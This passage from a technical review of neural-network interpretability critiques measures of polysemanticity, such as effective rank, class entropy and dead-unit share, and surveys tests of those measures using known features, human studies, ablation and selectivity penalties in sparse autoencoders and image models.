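Roy and colleagues applied the measures to sparse autoencoders trained on a six-layer Mamba model, which processes a sequence by updating an internal state. They withdrew their claim of a trend across layers, which had depended on cutoffs and leaked labels, and then used continuous measures. Effective rank was between 1.93 and 2.05 in every layer, and the participation ratio was about 1.1. These values describe the activations of the live autoencoder units, not the model's own layers.

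Only 67 to 69 units were live in each layer. The paper mentions SAEs with 1,024 and 32,768 units, so at least 93% of the units were dead whichever size was used. The authors take the low rank and the normalised class entropies of 0.94 to 0.97 to show that every layer is almost uniformly polysemantic.

But low rank is not evidence of polysemanticity. Three invented sets of 68 live units illustrate the problem:

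| Units | Effective rank | Normalised class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one signal unrelated to the market classes | 1 | 1 |
| Copies of one detector that fires only in falling markets | 1 | 0 |
| Independent mixtures of many unrelated signals | close to 68 | close to 1 |

The first two sets have the same rank, although one responds to all the classes and the other to a single class. The third set has the most clearly polysemantic units and a high rank. The observed values are closest to those of the first set, whose units are redundant.

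Some of the published correlations also suggest redundancy. Two units in the last layer had correlations of 0.793 and 0.771 with the same index of financial stress, so their correlation with each other must be at least 0.22. It would be about 0.61 if the index accounted for everything they shared. This is only one pair, chosen because both units track the index, so it cannot establish that most units are near-copies.

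The low values could have other explanations. Units that each mixed the same two signals in different proportions would also have an effective rank of about 2, and they would be polysemantic. The three parity neurons above had nearly the same effective rank and participation ratio as the financial model's units, although they were neither copies nor hard to describe. Roy and colleagues do not specify whether they centred the activations. If they did not, the low values could also come from a constant pattern of activity, because a participation ratio of 1.1 means that about 95% of the sum of squares lies along one direction, which could be the mean. Correlations between every pair of live units would help to separate these explanations.

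The high class entropy also has alternative explanations. The SAEs kept exactly 32 units active on each input, so with about 68 live units, the average one fired on 47% of inputs. If every unit fired in only one of the three market classes, the SAE would need at least 96 live units to keep 32 active in each class. With 68, at most 54 could be specific to one class, which rules out a fully monosemantic set but doesn't explain why almost no unit was specific.

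A better explanation may be that the representations contained little information about the labels, which alone would make the class shares nearly equal. A classifier using the SAE units had an F1 score of 0.398 (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.435 for a simple classifier on the raw inputs and 0.364 for one using SAE units from an untrained model. On labels constructed independently of the inputs, the trained model's units scored 0.343 and random features scored 0.315.

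### What each combination can mean

The next table lists possible explanations for each combination of the three measures. "Few" and "many" describe the average number of classes per live neuron, compared with a suitable chance baseline. Effective rank is low or high relative to the number of live neurons.

| Classes per live neuron | Effective rank | Dead share | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
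| Few | Low | Low | Many neurons are copies of a few class detectors; or the dataset has so few labels that broad features look specific |
| Few | Low | High | A small circuit has one detector per class, with some duplicates; or the network has lost capacity and treats most inputs alike |
| Few | High | Low | Each neuron represents its own feature; or each neuron has memorised a few individual inputs |
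| Few | High | High | A minority of neurons represent separate features and the rest are unused; or the sample is too small to activate neurons for rarer features |
| Many | Low | Low | The neurons are copies of a signal unrelated to the labels; or a few features are spread over all the neurons |
| Many | Low | High | A small circuit computes steps towards the label, as Leon's parity networks may do; or most units have died and the survivors no longer distinguish the inputs |
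| Many | High | Low | Each neuron mixes several unrelated features; or each detects one simple feature, such as an edge, that occurs in every class |
| Many | High | High | Too few neurons remain for each feature to have its own; or the live neurons detect common features and the task needs no others |

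## Tests against known features, human judgement and intervention

Every combination in the table above has at least two explanations, and choosing between them requires evidence from outside the activation matrix, not more precise computation of the measures. Researchers can check a measure on a network whose features they already know, ask people to interpret the neurons, or change the network and see what happens. They have mostly tested scores for individual neurons in these ways, so the results apply more directly to class counts than to effective rank or the share of dead neurons.

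### An index tested on known features

Bereska and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 came from toy models, in which the researcher chooses the features. Gupta and Kumar, in *DPMI*, tested a polysemanticity index on both a toy benchmark and a network that had learned its own features. For each neuron, the index fits a mixture of bell-shaped components, using a Dirichlet process to determine their number from the data. The score combines the number of components with their average separation, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap. However, the mixture may need several components to fit a single skewed group, so a neuron with one theme could still look polysemantic.

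On the toy benchmark, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the true polysemanticity and did better than seven other scores. Its AUROC was 0.877, meaning a random polysemantic neuron scored higher than a random monosemantic one 87.7% of the time. The second test used a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Such networks tend to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into its frequencies, provides an independent way to identify what each neuron responds to. Here the correlation was only 0.255.

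Gupta and Kumar stress that the second correlation, 0.255, is significant, with a p-value below 10⁻⁸, but a correlation of that size reaches such a p-value with only about 500 neurons. If the index and true polysemanticity both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.755 means that the more polysemantic of two random neurons has the higher index about 78% of the time. At 0.255 this falls to about 59%, and guessing would give 50%. Gupta and Kumar also call the Dirichlet process essential because removing it lowers the correlation by 0.040 to 0.045, but the gap between the two tests is 0.5, more than ten times as large.

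The same paper compares six architectures and reports a "cross-modal law" that language models are more polysemantic than vision models, by 0.8 standard deviations. The p-value, below 10⁻¹²⁹, must come from treating each neuron as an independent sample, but thousands of neurons from a few networks provide little evidence about language models in general. The index also agrees only weakly with the truth in a trained network, so it might also reflect other differences between text and images.

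### What monosemantic units cost a sparse autoencoder

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define polysemanticity for a sparse autoencoder whose true features are known. If dᵢ is the direction of unit i, v_ℓ is the direction of feature ℓ and the SAE has m units, then

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − max_ℓ cos²(dᵢ, v_ℓ))

A unit that points along one feature contributes 0. A unit that mixes k perpendicular features equally contributes 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two features and 0.9 for ten. P measures only mixing, so an SAE whose units all point along the same feature has P = 0 even though it misses all the other features.

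The definition works less well for features in superposition. Squaring the cosine makes opposite directions equivalent, so the pentagon's five directions lie on lines 36 degrees apart. Every direction in the plane is within 18 degrees of one of these lines, so no unit can contribute more than sin²(18°), or 0.095. With a hundred evenly spaced features, the limit is 0.001, and units with random directions would look almost perfectly monosemantic. The effect is weaker in layers with many dimensions, and it doesn't arise in the paper's closed-form results, which assume perpendicular features.

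Mencattini and colleagues relate P to the rate, which is the average number of active units per input, and to the distortion, which is the mean squared reconstruction error. Requiring a lower P can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion, because it leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. How much it costs depends on which features occur together. Suppose that features A and B are both present on 20% of inputs, B is present alone on 5%, C is present alone on 30%, and the rest contain no features:

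| SAE | Rate | Distortion | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for B and one for C | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One unit for A and B together and one for C | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Three units, one per feature | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

With two units, the best monosemantic SAE always misses A. The joint unit fires only when A and B are both present, so the second SAE makes an error only when B occurs alone. It also uses fewer active units. A third unit would remove the error but raise the rate. Under the paper's assumptions, the rate and distortion of a monosemantic SAE always add up to the average number of features present, which is 0.75 here.

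In this setting, replacing the unit for B with the joint unit lowers the distortion if B occurs with A more often than without it. Two common features can meet this condition without being correlated. Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on 20 artificial features in six dimensions, where the features cannot all be perpendicular. Penalising polysemanticity again worsened the best combinations of rate and distortion.

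They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without worsening rate or distortion requires different training data. But a unit that is polysemantic by this definition can still be easy to read. A person who can recognise A and B can predict exactly when the joint unit will fire. For example, if A were a beak and B were feathers, most people would call the unit a bird detector.

### Nine scores for autoencoders trained on a language model

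For a real language model, researchers have to rely on scores that might track polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues examined nine of them on published SAEs for Gemma, using results from SAEBench, a suite of tests by Karvonen and colleagues (2025). In AutoInterp, a language model describes each unit, and the score is how well the description predicts the unit's activity. Sparse probing measures how well a few units identify a given concept. The splitting and absorption scores detect concepts that the SAE has divided among several units. The other five measure whether changing selected units alters one concept or ability without affecting the rest.

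Mencattini and colleagues test these scores using the trade-off between rate and distortion. If one SAE has both a lower rate and a lower distortion than another, they expect a valid score to rate the first as at least as polysemantic as the second. V is the share of such pairs that a score puts in the opposite order. It should be 0, and would be 0.5 by chance. They also calculate a rank correlation ρ across all the SAEs, which should be close to 1. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest units active, while ReLU SAEs rely on a sparsity penalty.

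| Score | V, TopK | V, ReLU | ρ, TopK | ρ, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| Isolation | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.39 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.13 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.61 | 0.86 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Disentanglement | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.00 | −0.49 |
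| Unlearning | 0.76 | 0.79 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| AutoInterp | 0.89 | 0.99 | −0.68 | −0.63 |

No score clearly passes, and AutoInterp, the most expensive, does worst. For the TopK SAEs, the paper reports that only splitting and sparse probing have a V below 0.5 and a positive ρ, but by its own figures absorption does too. None of the nine scores meets both conditions for the ReLU SAEs.

These failures are weaker evidence against the scores than they appear, because the test does not follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity achievable within given limits on rate and distortion. Relaxing the limits admits more SAEs, so the lowest value cannot rise. This is true of any score, even one assigned at random, and it does not determine which of two particular SAEs scores lower. For example, a badly trained SAE may activate more units than another, reconstruct less accurately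 and also mix more features. V would count this pair as a mistake even if the score measured polysemanticity correctly.

AutoInterp tended to score SAEs with lower rate and distortion as less polysemantic. It may measure the wrong thing, or some SAEs in the collection may have been better in all three respects. Mencattini and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient for a valid score, although a valid score need not meet it for every pair of SAEs.

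Zhang and Wang argue that a list of true features could in principle be inferred for a real language model if the SAE had about as many units as the model has features, and if the features were neither too broad nor too narrow for people to verify. The first condition is hard to check because nobody knows how many features there are. Their results also show that findings on artificial features may not hold for real models. In an SAE design called JumpReLU, descriptions were less accurate for the most dominant units than for the others. On synthetic data this gap was larger than in any other design, but on real language models it was not statistically significant. They suspect that the sparsity settings explain the mismatch.

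### Whether people agree with the scores

Dreyer and colleagues compared the SemanticLens scores with the judgements of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Each score had its own study, in which participants looked at the image patches that activated a neuron most:

| Score | Task | Results kept |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Pick the odd one out of three sets of ten images, two of them from the same neuron | 59 of 108 |
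| Clarity | Choose the clearer of two sets of ten images, and rate how easy the theme of one set is to understand | 74 of 90 |
| Polysemanticity | Say whether 20 images have one theme, two, three or more, or none | 85 of 108 |

The computed scores had correlations above 0.74 with people's answers. In the polysemanticity study, an answer of "one" counted as 0, "two" or "three or more" as 1, and "none" as 0.5. The polysemanticity score predicted these answers better than clarity did, so comparing two clusters adds information beyond the average similarity of the images.

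The researchers discarded 88 of the 306 results, mostly because participants did badly on questions with a known answer. Excluding inattentive participants is reasonable, but these questions may also screen out people who see the images differently from the embedding model. In the polysemanticity study, for example, the control images came from neurons with the highest clarity scores. The check was more likely to remove anyone who disagreed with those scores, which would raise the correlation.

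In the similarity study, people found the odd set 85.6% of the time, while comparing embeddings found it more than 97% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures can be more reliable than people, though they caution that participants on this platform have an incentive to hurry. The embedding model's higher accuracy is also not evidence that it judges legibility better, because the correct answer depended on which neuron the images came from, and the model could succeed by using differences that no person could describe.

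The main limitation is that participants saw only the images that activated a neuron most strongly and did not predict its response to new ones. For example, they would probably rate Gale and colleagues' monarch butterfly neuron as very clear, although some pictures of monarchs did not activate it at all.

### Whether people can predict a unit's activity

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a larger study in which people predicted how units would respond to new images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further images activated it more. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images generated to raise or lower the unit's activation. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine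 image networks, and 30 people saw each unit.

With photographs as references, people chose the right image about 80% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials. This was the easiest version of the task, because the two images they chose between were among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance fell sharply when the images were less extreme, so a person may recognise what activates a unit most strongly but be unable to predict its ordinary behaviour.

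A polysemantic unit can do well on this task. Suppose that half of a unit's strongest images show lipsticks and half show wild boars. If nine reference images are drawn at random, the chance that none shows the same subject as the test image is (1/2)⁹, or 0.2%, so a participant would almost always have a matching picture. With ten equally common subjects, the chance of having no match is 39%. The task therefore penalises units with many meanings much more than units with two, although both kinds would have a high class count if the meanings were labelled classes.

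#### Larger networks

Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant benefit from scale, although the networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but when people were given photographs as references, accuracy was unrelated to how well they could predict the units' responses.

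Larger networks have more units and so less need for superposition, which was one reason to expect a benefit from size. The result does not show that superposition stayed the same, because units could have gone from two meanings to one without becoming much easier to predict in this task. The SemanticLens scores suggested that wide networks were less polysemantic than narrow ones, but they covered only the last hidden layer, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers.

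The study also included an adversarially trained ResNet-50. When the references were synthetic pictures, people predicted its units' responses much better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. With photographs, most differences between networks were not significant. Adversarially trained networks may therefore have a reputation for being readable partly because their synthetic pictures are clearer, and not only because of what their units respond to. This would help explain how Bereska and colleagues could find more superposition in some of these networks despite that reputation. Photographs helped people more than synthetic pictures did in all nine networks, which extends Borowski and colleagues' earlier result for GoogLeNet.

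#### Comparing people's scores with the three measures

Neither user study was designed to test class counts, effective rank or the share of dead neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues published their participants' responses, so a researcher could calculate a class count for each of the 767 units and check how well the count predicts participants' accuracy.

The comparison would be harder for the other two measures, because they describe whole layers. With an average value for each of nine networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. A dead unit could not be included in the task, because no image activates it more than any other.

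### Removing selective units

Ablating a unit, here by setting its activation to zero, tests whether the network uses it, not whether a person can read it. Leavitt and Morcos review studies that used ablation to test class selectivity and reached conflicting results. Morcos and colleagues (2018), using ablation and other techniques, found that networks with more selective units generalised no better, and in some cases worse. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed these results when they removed one unit at a time, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively.

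Zhou and colleagues (2018) replied that the damage may not show in overall accuracy. They found that removing a selective unit could reduce accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class the unit preferred. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to compensate. Even without those gains, if a network has 1,000 equally common classes and accuracy on one falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

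Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. In the layer with ten groups of ten identical neurons, removing one neuron weakens its feature's signal by a tenth, which might not change any of the network's decisions. Testing that neuron alone would then suggest that it doesn't matter, even though it is monosemantic and easy to read, and the network may depend on its feature.

### Training networks to be less selective

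Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because it breaks a network that has already come to depend on them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They used the loss

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The mean is taken over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Each setting has 20 networks, trained with different random seeds.

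Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean selectivity of a ResNet20 could be cut by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. For example, a unit with a selectivity of 0.5 responds three times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others on average. Dividing that selectivity by 2.5 gives 0.2, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5, and dividing it by 20 gives 0.025, a ratio of 1.05. Rewarding selectivity, even slightly, significantly reduced accuracy in every network and dataset tested.

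Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity off the neuron axes, as a rotation would. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotations. If the penalty had only rotated the representations, a penalised network would be about as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one. At almost every penalty strength, it was less similar to the ordinary network. They also searched for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity, and found that the penalty had reduced this maximum too.

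Adding a positive constant to all of a unit's activations can also lower its selectivity index, although the unit distinguishes the classes exactly as before and the next layer can subtract the constant. For example, if a unit's average response is 1 to one class and 0 to the rest, its selectivity is 1, and adding 1 to all its activations lowers the index to 1/3. CCA ignores such constants too, so they cannot account for the whole change.

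These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers do not need highly class-selective units to be accurate. They do not show whether the less selective networks are harder to read, because nobody tried to describe their units. The units might have become unreadable mixtures, or they might detect edges, textures and parts that occur in many classes. A unit can be useful and readable without being selective, as in the invented parity circuit.

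### Interventions on concepts, dead neurons and directions

A more direct test is to suppress the units for a concept and check whether this removes that concept and nothing else. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026) did this in the language models Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. SAE units were less polysemantic than the models' own neurons and separated concepts better. They also allowed more precise control under partial suppression, but the paper does not report this advantage for setting units to zero. The least disruptive method chose how far to suppress a unit based on the distribution of its activations for each concept. This fits Haider and colleagues' finding that zeroing a neuron only when its activation is within a concept's typical range spares other concepts. A unit's apparent precision therefore depends partly on the intervention, so a unit that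 fails an all-or-nothing ablation may still allow precise control.

For dead neurons, ablation adds no information, because setting a silent neuron to zero changes nothing on the inputs examined.

To test effective rank in the same way, we remove directions instead of neurons. In the parity circuit, the strongest direction accounts for 93% of the centred variance. If we keep that direction and remove the other two, the remaining coordinate rises steadily with the sum s. A single cutoff on that coordinate can classify at most six of the eight combinations correctly, whereas the full circuit gets all eight right.
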